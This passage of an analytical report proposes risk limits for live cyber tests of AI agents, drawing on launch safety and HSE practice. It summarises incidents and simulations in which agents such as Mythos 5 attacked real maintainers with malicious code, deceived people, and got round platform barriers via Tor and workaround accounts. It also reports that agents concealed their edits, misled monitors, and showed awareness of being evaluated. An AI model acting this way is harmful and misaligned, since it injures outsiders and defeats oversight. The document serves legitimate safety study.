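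A single limit also lets the tester trade one group's safety for another's. Suppose better controls halve the expected data loss, saving $300. The chance of a serious injury could then rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,200 without the total exceeding the limit, and the people who might be injured are probably not the ones whose records are now safer.

Separate limits have the opposite weakness. A campaign exactly at all five limits would pass, although its expected cost would be about $2,150, well above the $1,420 that the single limit allows. Separate limits also ignore how serious the harms are relative to each other, so exceeding the limit on wasted hours by one hour stops a campaign just as doubling the permitted risk of injury does.

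Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. Money can largely make up for clean-up work, lost fees and wasted hours, so the tester can reasonably add these together under one financial limit. Injury, exposed personal data and deception should each have a separate limit, which should not be raised because other harms are low. Unauthorised access should also have its own limit, for legal as well as ethical reasons.

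### Who is exposed

If a company offers its own systems to be attacked in a test, its losses don't count toward the limits. The asset limits in eCFR's *Safety criteria* similarly exclude facilities near the launch point that support the launch. But the company can consent only for itself, so customers whose records are on its servers are still third parties.

Platforms such as GitHub and PyPI, the public registry for Python software, carry traffic from many tests and are likely to be involved when something goes wrong. They also have staff and tools for dealing with abuse. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package automatically. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's test broke its terms of service, then helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. A tester can identify these platforms beforehand and ask for their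 agreement, including on how much disruption they will accept. A collective limit on disruption should be enough for them, ideally one that covers all of a tester's campaigns.

People who use software after an agent has tampered with it are much harder to identify. Mythos 5 was not targeting the security company that ran its package and had no information that the company existed. Each user may face only a small risk, but the software could have a handful of users or millions. An individual limit would do little to protect them. They need a collective limit and a limit on how bad the outcome could be if the attack succeeded, and the possible loss may have no clear ceiling.

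The case for a separate individual limit is strongest for people the agent singles out. In launch rules, the most exposed person is usually someone near the flight path. In an agent test, it is whoever controls something the agent is trying to obtain. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the agent will attack a software maintainer during a test campaign. If it were equally likely to pick any of 10,000 maintainers, each would face a risk of 1 in 500,000. But if the exercise relies on software that one person maintains, that person may face nearly all of the 1 in 50 risk. An average over all maintainers would hide this, just as a collective limit can hide the risk to one household beside a launch site.

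Testers can often identify the most exposed people before a campaign by listing who maintains the software installed on the test machines and checking whether the fictional target shares its name with a real organisation. A shared name led to the incident that Anthropic in July considered the most serious of the three it had found. The same organisation or maintainer could be the obvious target every time someone runs the exercise, so the individual limit should cover repeated campaigns, unlike the individual limit in launch rules, which applies to each launch separately.

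### An agent chooses its target

The main objection to borrowing launch limits is that falling debris is an accident, whereas an agent picks its target and may deceive it. AISI said of its incident that it had not previously seen "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person", according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, which would make the attack a kind of mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident offline. During a long run, software periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating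 the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use them too.

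These results are strong evidence that the attack wasn't an innocent mistake, but they don't show that the model wanted to hurt anyone. The researchers think its reasoning was probably biased towards completing the task. When Anthropic edited the record of a different incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in Anthropic's incidents, whereas the agent in AISI's test edited its posts to look harmless.

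Whatever the agent believes, it can adapt to obstacles. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It looked for a free number, tried several ways of getting money to buy one, and then found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number. AISI's agent got past some of GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. In the simulated tests that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 and two other models mostly gave practical barriers as their reason for not completing an attack, while five others mostly gave harm or scope. More capable successors to the first three models may get past the barriers that stopped them.

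### Law and consent

Unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime however small the expected loss. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by using a computer with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised, even if they do no damage. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, likewise makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A tester therefore cannot make a planned break-in lawful by calculating that it would cost the victim only £5.

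These laws apply less clearly when an agent breaks in against the tester's wishes, because both offences depend on intent. But section 3 of the British act also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer. A tester who writes down that a campaign will probably cause two intrusions, and then runs it, has created a record of having foreseen them. A numeric limit could therefore weaken the tester's legal position if it treated a certain number of intrusions as permitted.

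According to Bit by Bit's *Four principles*, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a commission in 2010 after ethical failures by computer security researchers. The commission produced the *Menlo Report*, which takes three principles from the Belmont Report on research involving people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It adds respect for law and the public interest. To apply these principles, researchers identify everyone with a stake in the work, seek informed consent, weigh risks against benefits and consider whether the burdens fall fairly.

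Nobody asked the maintainer in AISI's test for consent. American rules for research on people allow an ethics board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A test in which an agent might put malicious code into someone's project would be unlikely to meet the first condition. The second is also doubtful, because Järviniemi and colleagues studied the same behaviour in 100 simulated scenarios without exposing anyone. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. If models increasingly recognise simulations, the argument for live tests will become stronger, even though the maintainer still won't have consented.

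### What a limit on accidents can cover

The best reply to these objections is that a numeric limit applies only after the tester has banned every intended intrusion. Launch safety follows the same order, and no regulator lets an operator aim a rocket at a village because the expected casualties are low. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* defines "acceptable" risk in this field as risk that society tolerates for the sake of some benefit, and adds that no hazard is acceptable if a safer approach would achieve the same objective. For agent tests, the equivalent first step is to state the boundaries in the prompt, check that closed environments are closed, and use monitoring that can intervene during a run. Anthropic adopted all three measures after finding that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

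The reply works well against the objection from planned wrongdoing. A tester who forbids contact with outsiders, builds the test to prevent it and would stop a run that broke the rule does not intend the attack, even if the agent in some sense does. A limit on the remaining risk is then an extra condition on the test, not permission to break in. A campaign whose risk exceeds the limit cannot go ahead, even though the tester has banned break-ins.

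Treating intrusions as residual risk works less well once the tester knows that the agent often ignores the ban on attacking outsiders. If comparable runs have already led to such attacks, another is a foreseeable result of running the test again, so calling it an accident is misleading. The tester should find and fix the cause before treating further intrusions as residual risk.

Consent remains the weakest point. People under a flight path don't consent individually either, but a public authority has set the limit on their behalf, and the operator must announce where debris from a normal flight is likely to fall. A private tester has no such authority over strangers and can't warn a maintainer the agent hasn't yet chosen. The tester can get agreement from platforms and from the people it identifies as most exposed, and promptly tell anyone else the agent reaches. A low limit reduces the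 risk to people who were never asked, but they still haven't agreed to it.

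## Setting the number

After deciding which harms to count, a tester has to decide how much of each to accept. That depends on what the test is worth and who bears the risk, so calculation alone can't settle it. Regulators in other industries have a few standard ways of justifying a limit, and these lead to very different figures for agent tests.

### Ways to justify a limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries chose their limits. Most seem to have copied figures from other industries or countries, though some reviewed the risks people accept in activities such as driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Many now limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but they agree much less about large accidents. The acceptable probability of an accident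 that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, so a tester who copies a limit still has to choose which regulator to copy it from.

American military test ranges justify their limits by comparing them with risks the public already bears. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) allows comparisons only with "comparable involuntary activities", meaning those that the government regulates or controls, that are of vital interest to the country, and that expose people to a risk of serious injury they did not choose.

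Cybercrime is a poor comparison for agent tests, even though everyone online already lives with it. It fails the ranges' first condition, because governments try to stop it rather than license it. It is also so costly that the comparison would justify almost any amount of testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A thousand break-ins by test agents, at $100,000 each, would add 0.02% to the $500 billion.

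Cost-benefit analysis compares the price of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In the previous section's invented campaign of 100 runs, the expected cost to outsiders was $1,125. Suppose the agent needs the internet only to download software, and the tester could build an offline copy of the software library for $3,000. If the copy would prevent $1,000 of expected harm, it isn't worth building for this campaign alone. But if the tester can reuse it in 20 similar campaigns, it costs $150 per campaign and is clearly worthwhile.

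More seriously, the method sets no upper limit on risk, so a valuable enough test could justify any amount of harm to a few outsiders. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes this criticism in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) and avoids the problem by dividing risks into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one member of the public | What the operator must do |
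|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

"Reasonably practicable" means that the operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The rule is meant to favour safety, so the tester might have to build the $3,000 offline copy even for a single campaign. HSE describes the figures as guidelines. In 2025 it was reviewing its advice to inspectors on reasonable practicability but did not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

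Agent testers could adopt the bands but not the figures, which apply only to deaths. Even for deaths, HSE does not apply precisely the same limits to every industry as to nuclear power. The top band would suit the risk to a person the agent singles out, such as a software maintainer. If the probability of an attack on that person were above a set limit, the test would not go ahead, however useful it was.

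The bottom band reflects the idea that some risks are too small to regulate. For agent tests, any exemption has to apply to the total risk across runs, because almost any single run looks harmless. The invented campaign has a 1 in 20,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, which is only 1 in 2 million per run. If a regulator exempted every run with a risk below 1 in a million, this tester could carry out any number of them.

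HSE's experience with domestic gas is another warning against relying on the bottom band. In the late 1990s gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. Similarly, a low average risk would not excuse an agent tester for failing to check that an exercise has a solution.

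HSE also describes a technology-based criterion, under which a risk is acceptable if the operator uses state-of-the-art controls. Anthropic's August rules for outside testers come closest to this. It is easier to check whether a tester followed such rules than whether it met a numeric limit. However, the rules don't state how much risk remains when a tester follows them all, or how much would be too much.

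### Per run, per campaign or per year

A limit means little unless it states which activity and period it covers. A tester who applied the launch limit of 1 in 10,000 to each agent run would appear to match launch safety while permitting far more harm in total. At that limit, 200 launches a year allow 0.02 expected casualties, while a million agent runs would allow 100. The 141,006 cyber runs that Anthropic searched in July would have allowed 14.

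Koessler and colleagues point out that limits are set per flight-hour in aviation and per reactor-year in nuclear power. A limit that covers a shorter period or fewer hazards must be lower to give the same protection. A person exposed to 100 launches a year, each at the individual limit of 1 in a million, would face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. This equals HSE's upper limit, although the launch figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths.

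Operators can also get a larger allowance when a rule sets separate limits for parts of their activity. The FAA's 2016 rule in the Federal Register gave launch and reentry separate risk limits, so a mission with both is allowed twice the expected casualties of a launch alone. An agent tester could likewise double its allowance by splitting one campaign into two decisions, each with its own limit. A yearly limit removes this incentive.

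For test ranges, the Range Commanders Council limits expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 per mission and 0.003 per year, so 30 missions at the full limit would use up the year's allowance. A range may rely on the yearly limit alone if its operations are frequent and each carries only about a hundredth of the risk allowed per mission, which would permit about 3,000 operations a year. Agent runs fit this description better than rocket launches do. A yearly limit could be the main constraint on them, with a campaign limit to stop one risky test from using most of the allowance.

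A tester can derive the smaller limits by division:

campaign limit = yearly limit ÷ campaigns per year

run limit = campaign limit ÷ runs per campaign

Suppose ten laboratories share a yearly allowance of 0.003 expected serious injuries, a figure taken from the test ranges, and each conducts 20 campaigns of 100 runs.

| What the limit covers | Calculation | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
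| All laboratories for a year | | 0.003 |
| One laboratory for a year | 0.003 ÷ 10 | 0.0003 |
| One campaign | 0.0003 ÷ 20 | 0.000015 |
| One run | 0.000015 ÷ 100 | 0.00000015 |

The invented campaign's 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious injury (0.00005) was only half of the launch limit, but here the same chance is more than three times the campaign's share.

The division is valid even if runs affect one another, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. But equal shares may not be appropriate. In AISI's test, some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had created, so the later runs may well have been riskier. It is therefore best to use the run limit for planning and enforce the campaign limit.

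A limit on the probability of an event can be divided the same way. If a campaign of 100 runs may carry at most a 1% chance of a break-in, keeping each run's chance below 0.01% is enough, because the chance of at least one break-in cannot exceed the sum of the runs' chances.

The tester also has to decide how far ahead to look. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month horizon may suit the business cycle, but note that it would miss harms that take years to develop. An agent may steal a password that a criminal uses two years later, or leave malicious code that nobody runs until the following spring. The tester should count all the harm expected from a test in the year the test is run, whenever the damage would occur. The total should include harm expected from tests meant to be offline.

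### Who shares the yearly allowance

The ranges' yearly figure applies to each range separately. If ten laboratories each adopted it, outsiders would face 0.03 expected injuries a year instead of 0.003, and every new laboratory would add to the total. A software maintainer is no safer when the same total risk comes from ten careful companies than when it comes from one careless one. A shared allowance would cap the total, but someone would have to divide it among the laboratories.

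Equal shares of the allowance would be simple, but a laboratory that rarely needs live access could leave its share unused while another postponed an important test. Shares in proportion to the number of runs would reward laboratories for running more. If laboratories could trade shares, those with good containment could sell what they didn't need, but the richest buyer would not necessarily have the most informative test. It seems better to reserve part of the allowance for new models, whose abilities are least known, and to require testers to share results so that they don't use the allowance twice to answer the same question. AISI and the contractor Irregular both tested Mythos 5, for example. The rules would also have to state whether an outside test counts against the developer's share or the tester's, because each might otherwise assume that it counts against the other's.

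Each of these arrangements needs a body that can see every laboratory's tests. Anterola and colleagues, who propose common thresholds for AI companies, found no body or law that could enforce them. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework but not for exceeding a limit shared with others.

### What developers and researchers have proposed

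At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. Most have chosen *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, such as being able to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. They could instead use *risk thresholds*, which state how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be.

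OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't set a maximum probability. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold as of February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with biological weapons, identify a real concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

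These thresholds would help little with live agent tests even if they were precise. The harm in the 2026 incidents was far below thousands of deaths, and also far below the level in SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Testers also often connect an agent to the internet to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, so the threshold can't determine whether that test is safe to run.

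*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability thresholds mostly reflect whether a harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. Those circumstances matter a great deal in agent testing, because the same model may be dangerous with an open internet connection and nearly harmless without one. The paper also criticises *marginal risk*, the practice of measuring only how much risk a system adds to a baseline. If every company takes its competitors' current models as the baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising. Laboratories could make the same mistake by comparing their tests with one another's.

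Few companies have said how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. The grades cover only the frameworks, so some companies may have stricter internal limits. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that the difficulty of the subject is not the only reason for the low scores.

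Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are stated in terms of what society cares about, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. In a similar approach to agent tests, testers would use a harm limit to choose simpler rules, such as which websites an agent may visit.

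Anterola and colleagues propose a reference level of $1 billion a year in harm added by AI. To estimate the added harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year for each type of cyberattack by the probability of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the results. They estimate that giving the public access to a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm. To bring this down to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access creates.

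They present this as an illustration, and it should not be read as a forecast. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and the result scales with the very uncertain $500 billion estimate of existing cybercrime. The reference level also mixes two periods, since SB-53's $1 billion applies to one incident, while their total covers a whole year and consists largely of small frauds. Their conclusion that public access exceeds the reference level is more reliable, because it holds across the full range of estimates for existing cybercrime.

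The risk model covers only people misusing AI. Under it, keeping an AI model inside the company is the only arrangement that clearly meets the limit, yet several of the 2026 break-ins happened during developers' own tests, before the AI models were public. A limit for agent tests needs a separate estimate of the harm the agent might do on its own.

### The dispute over who decides

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers should not be setting these thresholds. In their account, elected representatives, regulators and expert consensus largely determined how safe nuclear power and other dangerous technologies had to be in the United States. AI companies and AI safety organisations have since taken over that role, citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to humanity's existence. Khlaaf and Myers West say these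 groups have weakened the standards that AI systems must meet by replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that letting experts make the decision is a mark of autocracy. He also thought that democracies consider harm to individuals as well as to society, whereas autocracies put too much weight on society. This is another reason to protect a singled-out maintainer with a separate limit.

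The case for letting developers set the first limits is that they already accept some level of risk whenever they run a test, whether or not they write down a figure. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine it. An explicit figure also shows when a company later relaxes its standards. Koessler and colleagues add that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder to accept whatever risk is later estimated. AISI's old judgment about open internet access had neither advantage.

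The two sides disagree mostly about what to do until regulators set risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate body to define them, but want companies to start experimenting now. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where a developer's own threshold could undercut established standards. Agent tests have no comparable numeric standard, so the danger there is that a lenient first limit becomes the norm because nobody has proposed another.

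Launch safety offers some support for starting with limits set by the operators, since the FAA began with the Air Force's limits and only later revised them through public rulemaking. But the Air Force was a public body, as is AISI. That gives AISI a better claim than a private company to propose a figure, though it also has an interest in the result because it runs tests itself.

Starr himself suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which matches HSE's 1 in 10,000, and a design target of 0.1 per million. So his view of the technologist's role allows technologists to propose a limit, as long as someone else can reject it. On this view, a laboratory should publish its provisional limit and explain how it arrived at it, and a public authority should be free to replace it.

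Letting testers set limits and judge their own compliance also has a practical problem, because they can pass by producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates or asking separate assessors to judge different steps of a scenario. In an agent test, one person could estimate how often the agent contacts outsiders and another how much damage it does when it succeeds.

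### Weighing the benefit

Live tests distribute harm and benefit more unevenly than many other risky activities. A test that leads a developer to add a safeguard may make millions of people slightly safer, but if the agent attacks a maintainer, that person suffers most of the harm and benefits no more than anyone else.

The size of the benefit depends on what a test can show. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that success proves a model has an ability, while failure is weak evidence that it lacks one. For example, in one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo solved 5% of one type of problem. With better supporting software, the same model solved 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Tests can also give society early warning and give governments shared evidence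 for their decisions.

A tester should therefore count only the benefit that the internet connection adds. If an agent has already completed a difficult attack offline, repeating it online may reveal little that would change anyone's decision. The connection adds more when the agent has failed offline and a lack of online tools is a likely reason. Even then, a second failure would not show that the model is safe.

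Shipping regulators have tried to quantify such benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, they adopted from aviation a ratio between an industry's benefit to society and the deaths it causes, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for agent tests, because a developer may earn a great deal by releasing a model a month earlier, which does nothing for the maintainer. Only the public benefit counts in favour of exposing outsiders, and a test provides less of it if the results stay inside the company.

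HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Above that limit, benefits normally cannot justify the risk. Agent testers could treat their individual limit the same way. A large public benefit could still justify a higher collective limit, or an occasional exception to it. The Range Commanders Council lets a commander exceed its limits where the mission and national need warrant it, provided the commander understands the extra risk and the benefit and documents the decision, preferably beforehand. Agent testers should not make such exceptions to the individual limit, because a benefit to everyone else does not compensate the person the agent attacks.

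## Estimating how likely a run is to cause harm

A limit on expected harm is only useful if the tester can estimate how often a run will hurt somebody. Launch analysts trace a rocket failure through to its effects on the ground and assign a probability to each step. A tester can do much the same for an agent, from its first action outside the exercise to the damage it does.

### The steps from a run to harm

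For a test with a live connection, the calculation is

P = s × r × u × h

Here s is the probability that the agent acts out of scope at some point in the run, and r is the probability that such an action reaches a third party. For an action that does, u is the probability that nothing stops it in time, and h is the probability that harm then follows. If the test is supposed to be offline, the tester also multiplies by c, the probability that a connection is open anyway.

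With invented values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, P is 0.002, or one run in 500. A campaign of 100 such runs would produce 0.2 harmful runs on average.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or the estimate can be far too low. Suppose 90% of runs have a solvable task. In those, the agent goes out of scope 1% of the time and the monitoring misses 1% of what it does. The other 10% have an impossible task, and both figures are 50%. Each figure averages 5.9% over all runs, and multiplying the averages gives 0.35%. The true chance that the agent goes out of scope and the monitoring misses it is 2.5%, about seven times higher, because most of the bad behaviour happens in the runs where the monitoring is weakest. Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic found that the reasoning Mythos 5 used to justify its attack could also convince a monitor that the environment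 was simulated.

The evidence is strongest for s and r. AISI says that agents in all ten of its problem runs targeted real people and organisations, so its count measures the two steps together. Simulations can separate them, because researchers can watch an agent prepare an attack that it never sends.

There is much less evidence for u, which covers both the tester's own controls and the caution of whoever the agent approaches. In July the maintainer's caution did much to prevent harm. The tester can't control that caution, so it would be wiser to estimate u from the tester's own controls alone.

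AISI found no real-world harm from its ten runs, but with so few runs, h could still be as high as 26%. In Anthropic's four incidents, the agents got into real systems, and some took or deleted data. Those incidents were discovered because the break-ins succeeded, so they can't show how often attempts fail. The value of h also depends on what the tester counts as harm. If deceiving a person counts in itself, h is close to 1 once somebody has believed a fake identity.

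c is the easiest of these probabilities to reduce. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from one contractor, and checking the connection before each run would probably have prevented them. By contrast, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

### What the live runs show

AISI's test in July provides the best available count of out-of-scope behaviour with a deliberate live connection.

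| Models | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 6.6% |

The intervals come from the standard exact method for counts, which includes every underlying rate that would not make the observed result too unlikely. The last row has only an upper limit, so its interval includes every rate that would give 44 clean runs at least 5% of the time. That limit is about 6.6%, because at that rate the chance of 44 clean runs is 0.934^44, or about 5%.

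The last row pools five models, so it is weaker evidence about each one. If AISI divided the 44 runs about equally, each model had roughly nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 28%. The test therefore doesn't show that any one of the five would behave well in a larger campaign.

The overall 8.2% depends on how many of the runs used Mythos 5, so it isn't a general rate for AI agents either. Without that model, the rate would have been one run in 79. A tester planning a campaign with a single model should use that model's row, and plan for the upper end of its interval if outsiders would be harmed by an underestimate.

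There is also a selection effect. People are studying these 122 runs because something went wrong in them. AISI had run many earlier evaluations, and when it disclosed the incident it was still auditing them for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Anthropic's search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI counted any out-of-scope action. Anthropic's total also includes every run in which it thought Claude could have got online, and many of those agents may have had no working connection or no reason to look for one. AISI's rate is the better starting point for a campaign that deliberately gives agents internet access, sets them a hard task and uses no misuse filters.

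### How many clean runs are enough

If the true rate of bad runs is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

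| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

These are minimum figures. If one run goes wrong, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total, not 3,000, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A run also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a problem. Anthropic found three of the four incidents it now knows of in its first search. If a review catches three-quarters of bad runs, the tester needs about 4,000 clean runs instead of about 3,000.

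Most tests of this kind could not include 3 million runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 3 million runs would take about 3,400 years of agent time, or more than three years with 1,000 agents working in parallel. By then the developer would have replaced the model and would have to start the count again.

Live runs are also a bad way to collect this evidence, because collecting it puts outsiders at risk. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an average of three runs in every 3,000 would cause harm.

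Engineers met the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot show that such software meets its required failure rate, which can be as low as one in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their failure rates, because it assumes that the programs fail independently, which testers can't establish either.

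Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an analyst starts with no particular view of the failure rate, a period without failures gives only about even odds that the next period of the same length will also have none. By this reasoning, the 44 clean runs from AISI's five unaffected models give a 51% probability (45 ÷ 89) that the next 44 would be clean too. Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, could add only modestly to what testing shows.

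Testers therefore can't get very low figures for agent tests from a record of clean runs. The invented campaign has a 1 in 20,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, and confirming that from experience alone would take about 60,000 campaigns without an injury. In practice, the tester would calculate the figure by multiplying several larger probabilities, and it would be only as reliable as those estimates.

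### AISI's simulated attacks

Simulation lets researchers run many more tests without endangering anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 scenarios written by an automated system, repeating each scenario two to five times per model. Every scenario gave the agent a hacking exercise with a stated target, while another AI model simulated the outside world, including GitHub and its users. The researchers recorded how far each agent went towards attacking someone unconnected with the exercise, up to the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code.

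| Model | Simulated runs | Runs that reached attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The study is good evidence that the July attack wasn't a fluke. Six of the eight models attempted delivery at least once, and Mythos 5 did so in most of its runs. Turning the study's percentages into rates for a live test is much harder.

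One reason is that each scenario started the agent with a summary of earlier attempts at the exercise, all of which had failed. The 60% is therefore the probability that Mythos 5 attacks once it is stuck. To estimate the rate per run, a tester would have to multiply it by the share of live runs that get stuck in this way. If that share were a third, the rate would be 20% per run. The third is hypothetical, and the 9 in 43 that AISI saw live includes milder actions, so the similarity between the two rates doesn't confirm the estimate.

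Agents seem to be more dangerous late in a run. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company and attacked it. A short test would have recorded no attack.

The scenarios were also meant to provoke attacks, and the instructions for writing them described the kinds of situation likely to do so (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). However, longer tests might have produced more attacks, because many agents ran out of time while trying to open a simulated account, and Opus 4.8 reached its working memory limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

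Measured rates of harm depend heavily on a test's design, as Anthropic's simulation shows. Its researchers gave models an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In AISI's study, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 attempted delivery in at most 1% of runs. Anthropic's measure is broader, and the AI model that ran its simulation was trying to bring out bad behaviour. In both studies, Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than the other Claude models tested, and that result is more reliable than either set of percentages.

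### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks its environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol said so in 24% of its runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. If a model attacks because it believes no real people are involved, the simulation will overstate the risk of a live test.

Attacks in which the model said its surroundings were simulated should still count, because models in the 2026 incidents said the same of real people and real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed this kind of suspicion in the company's ordinary internal use, where nothing was simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake.

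*Evaluation awareness* can bias the results in the opposite direction. If a model detects that its behavior is being tested, it may behave well because of this, and the simulation will understate the risk. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose of the test 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often, and they also attacked least.

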